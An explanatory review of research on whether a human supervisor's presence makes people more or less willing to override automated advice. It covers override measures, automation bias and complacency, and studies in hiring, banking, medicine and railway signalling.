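# How a human supervisor's presence affects users' willingness to override automation

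## What counts as a supervisor being present, and what counts as an override?

Human supervision of automation means assigning a person to check an automated system, or the people who use it, while the system runs. Hospitals, airlines and armies all do this in some form, usually to catch the machine's errors. Knowing that a supervisor exists may also make a patient or passenger either more willing or less willing to overrule the machine.

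The user is the person who receives the automation's output, or relies on its actions, and may be able to overrule it. The supervisor is a human, other than the system's designer, whose job is to check the automation or the user while the system is running. A user overrides the automation when they reject, change or stop what it recommends or does.

### Four places to put the supervisor

Suppose a patient has high blood pressure, and each week software uses their home measurements to produce a treatment plan that specifies a drug and dose. The patient can follow the plan, take less than it prescribes, or refuse it.

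Suppose a doctor reviews every plan an automated system produces before the patient sees it. This is third-party supervision, and it gives the patient a reason to think the doctor has already caught the worst errors. If a nurse instead sees the same plan and readings at the same time as the patient, both are monitoring the system and either can object. Each may then leave the monitoring to the other.

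The clinic could also have the nurse supervise the patient rather than the plan, asking the patient every month to account for what they did with it. Her effect on overriding presumably depends on whether she questions every departure from the plan or unthinking acceptance of it, since these give the patient different incentives. If there is no nurse or doctor and the clinic tells the patient to compare each plan with the readings before taking anything, then the patient, as the user, is the supervisor.

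Who counts as the user and who counts as the supervisor depends on whose overrides are being studied. A doctor who reviews the software's plans supervises for the patient, but she is also a user, because she sees the output first. The clinic has two override rates, hers and the patient's, and they could move in opposite directions. A patient might also stop questioning plans because a doctor checks them, while the doctor approves them with little scrutiny.

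Supervision is nominal when it exists on paper or in the user's belief but corrects few errors or none. The patient reacts to what they believe the doctor does, but the doctor's supervision removes errors only if she finds them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites reports on Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces used in the Gaza war to list potential targets. According to those reports, human analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each proposed target before approving it. An organisation chart would show a human approver at that step, but a few seconds leave little time to check anything.

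### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe human control by its position relative to the "loop" that runs from a system's input to its effect on the world. A human is in the loop if they must approve each output, or can change it, before it takes effect, as when a doctor must sign a plan before it reaches the pharmacy. A human is on the loop if the automation acts by itself while they monitor it and can step in, as when an infusion pump adjusts a drip and a nurse can stop it. The human is out of the loop if nobody can change the output at run time, which is called fully automated control.

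In practice, being in the loop differs from being on the loop in what happens when the human does nothing. If the system needs a doctor's approval, her inattention holds up the plan, unless she signs without reading it. The pump, which the nurse only monitors, keeps running when she isn't paying attention. Neither position guarantees a correction. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from case studies of cars, airliners and missile defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

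The terms also don't specify which human they refer to. If a clinic removes the doctor's review, people may well call the treatment plan "fully automated", but only the doctor has been taken out of the loop. The patient still decides whether to swallow the tablet. An experiment that compares "doctor-reviewed" with "fully automated" plans may therefore leave the user's own ability to override the plan unchanged.

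### Why fully automated control is hard to compare

When nobody can override a system, its override rate is necessarily zero. That rate doesn't measure willingness to override, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the rate from a supervised system.

A similar difficulty arises at the opposite end of the scale, when researchers compare automation with no automation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

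Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these on average. Skitka reported this second figure only as a baseline, because the students without the aid had no instructions to follow or reject and so offered no comparison.

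Researchers have a few ways around the problem. One is to measure something that exists under every arrangement, such as uptake (how many people accept the service or act on its output), confidence, or the accuracy of the final result. These measures are useful, but uptake and confidence don't show how often people override. For example, a patient may gladly sign up for software-made plans and still reject many of them. Another way is to let users in both groups override and vary only what they know about a human check. Experiments of this kind have found that third-party checking raises people's use of advice, but they compare checked with unchecked advice, which is narrower than a comparison with fully automated control. Experiments on delegation instead vary whether people can override, to test whether they hand over a task more readily when they may change the answer afterwards.

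### Measuring an override

The simplest measure is the override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs the user could have overridden. It suits yes/no decisions and actions that a user either stops or lets run.

For numerical judgements researchers often use the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

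Suppose a person first estimates 50, the software advises 80, and the person settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 0.33, meaning the person moved a third of the way toward the advice. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Moving away from the advice gives a value below 0, and overshooting it gives a value above 1. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also needs an estimate made before the advice arrives, and most patients have no dose of their own in mind.

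The weight of advice does not reflect whether the advice was good. In the example, the person should not have moved at all if the true value was 50, and should have moved much further if it was 80.

The override rate has the same defect and can mislead badly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two users each receive 100 yes/no outputs from a system that is wrong in 10 of them. An override reverses the answer, so it corrects a wrong output but makes a right one wrong.

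| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Right outputs overridden (of 90) | 3 | 11 |
| Total overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 96 | 80 |

Both users have an override rate of 12%. The system alone would have scored 90, so the first user gains six correct answers and the second loses ten. An override is appropriate when the automation is wrong and the user's substitute is better. Only the first user meets both conditions most of the time. The second condition matters more with a drug dose, because a patient can correctly spot a wrong dose and replace it with a worse one. To distinguish between these users, a study has to record which outputs were wrong and report appropriate and inappropriate overrides separately.

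A third-party supervisor may catch errors before users see them, so a lower override rate under supervision can reflect better outputs, more deference, or both. Suppose ten of every hundred plans are wrong, and the doctor catches eight of them before the patients see them. Perfectly vigilant patients would then override two plans per hundred instead of ten, even though their vigilance has not changed. The cleanest experiments avoid this problem by showing the supervised and unsupervised groups identical outputs.

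Some failures to override involve no visible act that a study could count. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016), Drnec, Marathe and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is following an alarm or recommendation, from reliance, which is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. False alarms reduce compliance, and missed alarms reduce reliance. A patient who questions a plan that the software has not flagged is overriding an implied all-clear, but a study that counts only rejected recommendations would miss this.

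Researchers also measure how users monitor the system by recording how often they check the raw readings, where they look, and how long they take to notice a failure. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the display. Two other studies moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate the problem, which suggests that where people look is an imperfect guide to what they are attending to.

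### Trust, complacency and automation bias

Trust is the user's belief that the automation will help them achieve their goals in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure this attitude with questionnaires. Merritt and colleagues used a scale with six statements, such as "For the most part, I distrust machines", which people rate from 1 to 5.

Trust only loosely predicts overriding. Drnec and colleagues cite studies in which people reported high trust but chose manual control, and others in which people reported low trust but kept relying on a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. Skitka's students partly fit the second pattern. They underestimated how reliably the aid announced events, estimating it at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than students who had no aid. A rise in trust on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence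 by itself that people will override less.

Complacency is monitoring automation less than its error rate warrants, so that the user misses failures or catches them late. Merritt and colleagues draw on earlier work to define it as having three parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard, and performs worse as a result. The third part is contested. Some researchers infer complacency only when an error has slipped through, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular, and others prefer to compare the user's checking with an optimal rate. The second approach seems better, though harder to carry out, because a careless user of a reliable system may go months without encountering a failure. It also allows for the possibility that checking less often is sensible, since a patient whose plans have been right for two years has some reason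 to do so.

Questionnaires on complacency have tended to ask about trust. An older scale, for example, asked people whether they felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote new items about monitoring and gave them, with the older scale, to 475 people online. Only the monitoring items predicted how often respondents said they would check automation in imagined situations (the correlation between complacency and checking was −0.42). This is a modest result because the checking was also self-reported.

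Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, despite available evidence against it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it more widely in a 1998 study of airline cockpits, to cover two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation raised no alert. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated instruction when other information contradicts it. Omission errors overlap heavily with complacency, and commission errors are the clearer case of bias.

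In a classic study, *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave pilots in a simulator signs of an engine fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots who had it complied, despite cockpit indicators that pointed the other way. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Some pilots would therefore have shut down the wrong engine without automation, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to it. The cockpit equipment is more than thirty years old, so these percentages should not be read as current rates for pilots or anyone else.

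Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias by how the user treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, the user never consults it. In the strong form, the user is aware of the evidence but defers to the machine anyway. The remedies would presumably differ, since reminding a pilot to look at the gauges does little if the pilot has already looked. Override rates are the same kind of measure for both forms, so a study needs some record of what the user saw to distinguish them. Jovchevski and colleagues also hold that the concept does not cover operators who have no reasonable time to verify an output. They put the analysts who used Lavender in this group, if reports of how much time those analysts had are accurate.

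The opposite error is algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes discount or override it even when it outperforms human judgement. One person can make both kinds of error. The second user in the 100-case example rejected 11 correct outputs, which looks like aversion, and accepted nine wrong ones, which looks like complacency or bias.

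## Do people override less when told that a human has checked the system?

Sometimes they do. Bank customers followed software's investment advice more often when told that a banker had worked on it. But people rated a chatbot's medical advice no higher when told that a doctor had revised it. In most experiments on this question, researchers show people identical or nearly identical advice and vary how they describe its source, so a drop in overriding has to come mainly from what people believe or feel about the human.

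A human check could reduce overriding for two reasons. People may think the advice is more likely to be right because the human has caught mistakes or added knowledge (the better-quality mechanism). Or they may feel more comfortable following advice when a person stands behind it, whatever they think of its accuracy (the reassurance mechanism). Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trace reassurance to three possible sources: a human can share the blame if things go wrong, people may trust a person emotionally in a way they don't trust software, and they may feel some social pressure to go along. A human check could also make people less willing to follow the advice, for instance if customers think a banker adds bias to a sound calculation or suspect a sales tactic.

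The two mechanisms lead to different predictions. Suppose a clinic tells patients that a doctor reviews every treatment plan. If patients defer because they expect better plans, they should stop deferring once they learn that the doctor signs every plan without reading it. If they defer because a doctor's involvement is comforting, they may keep deferring because her name is still on the plan.

### A colleague who verifies hiring advice

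In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to imagine leading a team with a vacancy. Participants read a job profile and then three applications. After each application, they rated how well the applicant fitted the job, saw a recommendation from an AI system called TalentMatchPro, and gave a final rating. The researchers had invented the system and scripted its recommendations.

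The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which received different information about the advice. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice using the weight of advice (0 for ignoring it, 1 for adopting it fully), so a lower figure means more overriding.

| What participants learned | People | Mean weight of advice | Standard deviation | Difference from plain AI advice |
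|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice came from the AI | 46 | 0.06 | 0.64 | – |
| They could set the AI's priorities | 44 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 (p = .023) |
| A colleague used the AI to produce the advice | 47 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 (p = .068) |
| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's advice | 44 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 (p = .011) |

At these averages, someone who first rates an applicant at 50 and then sees a recommendation of 80 would move to about 52 with plain AI advice and about 60 with verified advice. Even when people believed a colleague had checked the advice, about two-thirds of the initial gap between their rating and the recommendation remained.

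The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Because Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below .0125, and only the verification result met that threshold. This doesn't show that verification works better than having a colleague use the AI. The gap between those two groups is 0.08, smaller than the standard error of about 0.10 on each comparison in the study. Zysk and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that the colleague who used the AI was in control of it, or may not have trusted him to use that control as they would wish. That may be right, but chance alone could account for the difference.

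The wide spread is a more serious problem. If everyone in the plain-advice group had scored between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.06 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.24. It was 0.64, so some people must have moved away from the advice or overshot it. The weight of advice is prone to extreme values because it divides by the gap between the first rating and the advice. Someone who starts one point below the advice and then moves three points further down scores −3 on that applicant. A few such scores could lower the mean of a group of 46, and Zysk and colleagues report no analysis that caps or removes them. The other three groups' means are all between 0.25 and 0.33, so the plain-advice group may have been unusually low and the human check may have had little effect.

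The reported statistics also contain an error. With 181 people in four groups, the overall test should have 177 degrees of freedom (people minus groups). The paper reports 183, which implies 187 people. Correcting this would hardly change the overall p-value of .041, but the mismatch makes it unclear exactly whom the researchers analysed.

Participants also saw only three scripted recommendations, too few to learn whether the advice was good, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. They had to give a rating before seeing the advice, as the measure requires, but Zysk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave algorithmic advice much more weight when they saw it before deciding. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a claim of verification can matter, but the size of the effect is only weakly supported.

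### A banker who works with the software

Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic study with one of Germany's biggest savings banks, which was exploring whether to let customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan, such as its interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default. It predicted correctly for 73% of the loans they had held back for testing.

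Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed ten loans each, once on their own and once after seeing the software's risk rating. They had the final say, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. In 30% of cases, the advisers disagreed with the software's recommendation on whether to invest, even after seeing its rating. Their recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the software's, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

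In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers visiting two branches, and 130 of them gave usable responses. Each customer considered the same ten loans and received 100 euros to invest or keep for each one. They decided once without advice and again after seeing a recommendation and a risk rating. A lottery would pay at least one participant in ten based on one of their decisions, so following or rejecting the advice could affect how much they earned.

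The researchers randomly assigned each customer to be told that the advice came from an AI, from a manager at their bank who had worked with the AI, or from a bank manager, with no mention of AI. The last two groups actually received the same advice. The banker-and-AI label stressed that the manager, never the AI, decided on the final recommendation, which goes further than claiming that someone has checked the output.

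Yang and colleagues found that final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often with the banker-and-AI label than with the AI label, after adjusting for differences such as age and the customers' initial decisions. The advice differed slightly between the two groups because the bankers' input had changed the risk rating on six of the ten loans and the recommendation on two. Yang and colleagues tried to adjust for this too, but the four loans with identical advice give a cleaner comparison.

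On those four loans, customers with the AI label went against the recommendation 31.7% of the time, compared with 20.8% for customers with the banker-and-AI label. Before they saw any advice, the AI group's decisions had differed from the recommendation in 31.1% of cases, so the advice had almost no net effect on them. The banker-and-AI group's decisions had differed in 34.5% of cases, and the advice reduced that by almost 14 percentage points.

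The human's involvement also seemed to matter more for riskier loans. When the advice rated a loan as more than moderately risky, the banker-and-AI label raised agreement by 21.3 points. For the remaining loans, the estimate was 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues think this suggests people rely on the human when they are uncertain. The pattern fits that explanation, but the margins of error on the two estimates overlap considerably, and Yang and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference.

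### Better advice or reassurance?

The banker-only label helps to separate the two mechanisms. Agreement was about 5 points higher when customers thought the banker had worked without the AI than when they thought the two had worked together, but the difference was not significant. If customers had followed the joint advice because they expected the banker and the AI together to make fewer mistakes than either alone, they should have followed the banker-only advice less.

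This is decent evidence against one version of the better-quality mechanism, the belief that two advisers are better than one. But it is consistent with a simpler version, in which customers think bankers judge loans better than software does. Those customers would follow advice more under either label that mentions a banker than under the AI label, which is what happened. Both banker labels also assured customers that the manager's commission gave the manager no reason to mislead them. The AI label had no equivalent, so some customers may have responded to that assurance.

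Yang and colleagues addressed these gaps in a 2024 online experiment. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed data from 87 of them. They used the same ten loans but dropped the banker-only label. Everyone received identical advice, with similar descriptions of its source, and learned that it was correct about 70% of the time. Participants still agreed with the advice more when told it came from a banker working with an AI, by 7.1 points after adjustment. The raw gap, 71% against 65%, was not statistically significant (p = .08). The adjusted effect is less than half the size of the one in the bank, although chance could explain that difference.

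Before they learned who their adviser was, participants also guessed how accurate different advisers would be. Their guesses averaged close to 70% for an AI and were significantly lower for a human banker. This counts against the idea that people followed the banker because they thought bankers were better at the task. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the effect of the label.

In a questionnaire afterwards, participants who had been unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust in their adviser if a banker was involved, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues found no matching pattern for trust in the adviser's competence, disappointment with its accuracy, or two other possible sources of reassurance, sharing responsibility and giving up some autonomy. They conclude that customers respond mainly to the comfort of human involvement,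 especially when uncertain, and that a belief in better advice doesn't explain the effect.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the label changed behaviour. Answers to the questions about competence were only weakly consistent with each other (a reliability score of 0.41, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the study could easily have missed a real change in how competent people thought the adviser was. Adding emotional trust to the analysis only reduced the label's effect from 7.1 to 5.9 points, leaving most of it unexplained. The researchers also measured trust after the decisions, so some people may have reported trusting the adviser because they had just followed its advice.

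Deferring more seems to have helped customers in this setting, where seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with the banker-and-AI label earned about 45% more from their final decisions than customers with the AI label, with almost all of the gain coming from the riskier loans. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so it doesn't mean 45% more euros. It also doesn't show whether customers did better than they would have without advice. Across all three groups, the average payoff from a decision fell slightly after the advice, from 115.2 to 110.8 euros. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same deference would hurt customers if the advice were poor.

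### A doctor who revises a chatbot's answers

The clearest contrary result comes from medicine. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments with analysis plans published in advance. One had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the other had 1,230 participants representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read four short exchanges in which a layperson received an answer to a question about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them, but participants read that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or the two together.

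In the first experiment, people rated the physician's answers as more reliable and more empathetic than the AI's, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations on each scale. The answers labelled as joint work were rated no higher than the AI's. The UK experiment produced the same pattern and added a question about willingness to follow the advice, which was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower whenever people believed an AI had been involved.

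Zysk and colleagues describe the joint label as advice from a human using AI, but in the UK experiment it referred to a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. This is clearly a human check, yet it did not detectably improve how participants judged the advice. With 410 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.27 standard deviations, though it might have missed a much smaller one.

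Participants in these experiments judged answers to other people's questions and reported how willing they would be to follow them, so they had nothing to override. The only behaviour the researchers recorded was whether people saved a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. They did so in 22.9% of cases when the answers were labelled as coming from a chatbot reviewed by a physician, 18.5% when labelled as from a chatbot alone and 19.3% when labelled as from a physician alone. Neither AI label differed significantly from the physician label. Reis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people are at least curious about such tools, but caution that curiosity doesn't mean they would follow the advice.

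Zysk and colleagues also cite Haupt and others (2024), who found that customers reacted better when human control over an AI was clearly visible. In two online experiments, participants read web pages from invented companies under different bylines. They found the text less credible than a human author's if the byline named only an AI, or a person "supported by" an AI. When the byline named an AI "controlled by" a person, credibility did not differ significantly from that of a human author. Participants thought the person "supported by" an AI had done more of the writing than the person who controlled one, so they seem to have cared more about who had final control over the text than about how much the human wrote.

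The Haupt result is weaker than it first looks. The main analyses compared each byline with a human author, so they don't directly show that a controlling human improved on an AI alone. Each byline also had only about 55 to 60 readers. A study with groups that small would more often than not fail to detect a gap as large as the one Reis and colleagues found, so the two studies may not conflict. The participants also read product information and a company's vision statement, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject.

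### Later surveys and label experiments

Research from 2025 and 2026 adds much more to what is known about trust than about overriding. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review from 2025, lists sixteen articles that link trust in medical AI to validation by a human or a professional. In three of them, patients were more likely to trust an AI that their own clinical team endorsed. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025) held workshops with clinicians and people with Parkinson's disease, and some participants described human review as a source of reassurance and accountability. That is close to the mechanism Yang and colleagues propose, though people's accounts of why they trust something are not strong evidence about what they do.

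Other studies suggest that an AI can also lower people's opinion of the human. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 American adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the doctor was said to use AI, even for administration. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to between 3.15 and 3.32. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an earlier experiment on supportive messages that carried a human's name. Readers found the messages less empathetic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. The AI may have similarly lowered people's opinion of the reviewing doctor in the study by Reis and colleagues.

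*Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed patients about documents on clinical trials. They trusted AI working without people the least and people working without AI the most. Combining the two can therefore appear to raise trust if a researcher compares it with AI alone, or to lower trust if the comparison is with people alone.

People also respond to the advice itself, as well as to its label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), participants found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from either of two AI sources, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. If the same is true of advice that a human has checked, people may still reject a surprising recommendation after a doctor has approved it. A check may be most useful in those cases, since people need little persuasion to accept advice they already agree with.

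### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues started with an AI and added a banker, while the 2025 study of American adults started with a doctor and added an AI. Their results can both be true if people rank a human alone at least as high as a human with an AI, and both above an AI alone. But this can't explain why Yang and colleagues found a clear benefit and Reis and colleagues found none, because both compared an AI alone with an AI plus a human.

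The subject matter doesn't seem to explain it either. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite suggests people accept algorithms more readily for objective tasks, such as assessing a loan, than for personal ones. If so, a human should have added more in medicine than in banking, but the opposite happened.

The human's role is a more plausible explanation. The bank told customers that the manager made the final recommendation, whereas the medical label presented a chatbot as the source and a doctor as its editor. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would still make the decision. The Haupt bylines offer weaker support. The hiring experiment counts against this explanation, because the colleague who only verified the AI's output did at least as well as the one who used the AI to produce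 his own advice. However, that experiment was too noisy for this to be a strong objection.

Who the human is may also matter. The customers were in their own branch and heard that the adviser was a manager at their bank, while the reviewing doctor was anonymous and on a digital platform. This idea fits the studies in which patients trusted an AI more after their own clinical team endorsed it.

The effect may also depend on whether people have something to lose. If a human mainly provides reassurance, the effect should be largest when people are unsure and the result affects them. The customers were in that position, unlike the participants who rated a stranger's question about acid reflux. The smaller effect in the online loan experiment, where each decision was worth at most a pound or two, is consistent with this. Zysk's participants had nothing at stake and still seemed to respond to verification,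 but that is the least reliable of the positive results.

None of these studies varied the human's role, the human's identity and the stakes separately, so it is impossible to tell which matters most. An experiment in which people received advice about their own health, reviewed by either their usual doctor or a stranger, would help a good deal.

The bank study provides limited evidence about the effect of a human who only checks the output, because the bankers also decided what to recommend. The hiring experiment and the UK medical experiment come closest to testing a check alone, but their results conflict. The hiring experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice, which is closer to measuring overriding, but it was small and its data were erratic. The medical experiment was much larger, but it only asked people what they would be willing to do. A human with visible authority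 over the advice probably makes people override less, at least when they are unsure and have something at stake. It is still unclear whether simply telling people that someone has checked the system has the same effect.

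## Is the extra trust that human oversight brings deserved?

Whether the extra trust is deserved depends mostly on how many errors the supervisor corrects, and the evidence suggests that this number is often small. In many experiments, adding a human to an accurate system made the results worse. People also want other things from a supervisor, such as an explanation or a chance to appeal, and she may provide those even if she corrects few errors.

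### What people expect the human to add

Naomi Aoki (2021) concluded from an online experiment about nursing-care plans that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust in AI. Later research broadly agrees. For *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. They randomly assigned respondents to read about decisions with human involvement or decisions supported by an automated AI system. Respondents trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except in investment. AI lowered trust less among people who understood it well, had few privacy concerns or had an open personality.

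The exception for investment is surprising, because the German bank customers followed advice on loans more often when a banker was involved. But those customers were deciding with real money, whereas the Hungarian respondents were only giving an opinion. Langer and Landers (2021) raise this problem for the whole field in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, warning that researchers rely too heavily on short invented scenarios, so the findings may not generalise. They reviewed studies of workers affected by automated decisions and of people who observe such decisions, and found that reactions differ when a human keeps some control.

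Human involvement may also soften people's reactions to an AI's mistakes. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, the public reacts less negatively to AI's medical errors when doctors seem actively involved in how the AI is used.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes what people think the human contributes. They expect a human to catch errors, and they think people are better than machines at showing empathy and considering individual circumstances. They assume a doctor could explain a diagnosis and that someone will answer for it if it proves wrong. Some think it would be easier to persuade a human to change a decision. A human may also make the process feel more familiar.

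Any of these expectations can be wrong. A diagnosis doesn't become more accurate just because a doctor approves it. The doctor may be unable to explain how the software reached it, or may lack the authority to change it. In-Mind warns that in such cases a human's mere presence can create undeserved trust.

### Does stated trust affect what people do?

Undeserved trust matters more if people who trust a system also overrule it less. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, looked for this link among UK railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting, which uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. Signallers monitor the system and can override it by setting a route before it does or by disabling it on part of the track. They are therefore both supervisors on the loop and users of the system.

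A researcher watched 21 signallers for 90 minutes each (three of them twice) and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening, although the time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS".

Balfe and colleagues grouped signallers by comparing them with others at the same workstation at the same time of day, so train traffic was nearly identical. The eight who intervened least reported more trust than the five who intervened most, and were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. Signallers who spent the most time on things other than signalling were more confident that the system was right when they were unsure. Trust was not linked to time spent monitoring.

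This is suggestive evidence at best. Only 19 signallers entered the analysis of trust. If the researchers tested all 19 statements against all three activities, about three of the 57 comparisons would look significant by chance, whereas nine did. The signallers filled in the questionnaire after the session, so a frustrating session might have led to both more interventions and lower ratings. Balfe and colleagues also didn't assess whether the interventions improved anything, so the more trusting signallers may have been complacent or better at recognising when no intervention was needed.

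### How good does the supervisor have to be?

A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to defer to a supervised system. Suppose a user gets 80% of yes/no cases right alone, while the system gets 75% right. In 1,000 cases the system makes 250 errors, and the user is right in 80% of those, or 200. The system is right in the other 750, and the user is wrong in 20% of those, or 150. They therefore disagree in 350 cases, and the system is wrong in 200 of them, or 57%, so the user should override it when they disagree.

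Now suppose a supervisor corrects some of the system's errors before the user sees its answers.

| | No supervisor | Supervisor removes 60% of errors | Supervisor removes 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the user (per 1,000 cases) | 250 | 100 | 225 |
| Disagreements between user and system | 350 | 260 | 335 |
| Disagreements in which the system is wrong | 200 (57%) | 80 (31%) | 180 (54%) |
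| Accuracy if the user always overrides | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the user always defers | 75% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Better choice when they disagree | Override | Defer | Override |

A user who starts deferring is right to do so with the first supervisor but mistaken with the second, even though the user may have heard the same thing about both, that "a human has checked this".

The calculation assumes that the user's errors are independent of the system's remaining errors and that the supervisor adds no new ones. The independence assumption affects the percentages but not which choice is better. On yes/no cases, the user and the system give the same answer when both are wrong, so the system is wrong in most disagreements whenever it makes more errors than the user overall. In this example, the supervisor must cut the system's errors by at least 20%, from 250 to 200, before deferring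 is as good as overriding.

The assumption about new errors matters more. If the supervisor catches 60% of the errors but introduces errors into more than about 13% of the correct outputs, the user should go back to overriding. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that the user can't tell which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. A user who can tell could do better than either rule by overriding only when confident.

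Undeserved trust does little harm in this example. Deferring to the weak supervisor lowers accuracy from 80% to 77.5%, while refusing to defer to the good one keeps it at 80% when it could be 90%. Undeserved trust would do much more harm with a poor system. If the system erred in 40% of cases and the supervisor corrected nothing, deferring would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points.

### How many errors do supervisors remove?

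*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a supervisor in the loop.

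On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The first result explains why a doctor may find an AI helpful. To learn whether the doctor improves the AI's output, a patient needs to compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone.

Whether adding a person improves on the AI alone depends on which was better to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and so outperformed the AI by more than that.

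Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single research team, which used an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Adding a person therefore cut the AI's errors from 27 per 100 to 10, a net reduction of 63%, about the same as with the good supervisor in the illustration. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so adding a person raised the AI's errors from 27 per 100 to 31.

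Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. This is plausible, and a simple calculation supports it. In-Mind gives the hypothetical example of diagnostic software that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If their errors are independent, the software is wrong in only 31% of their disagreements, as shown in the middle column of the table. A doctor who always kept her own answer would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To do better than the software, she would have to recognise which disagreements were due to its mistakes.

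In-Mind also cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing performance. It concludes from that paper and from Vaccaro and colleagues that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI becomes more advanced. If so, supervision may improve accuracy less as systems get better, even if the public finds it just as reassuring.

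There are reasons not to apply the average from Vaccaro and colleagues too widely. Results varied enormously between experiments. Using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also inflates it slightly, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. People in experiments may also have less chance to learn than people who supervise a system for years.

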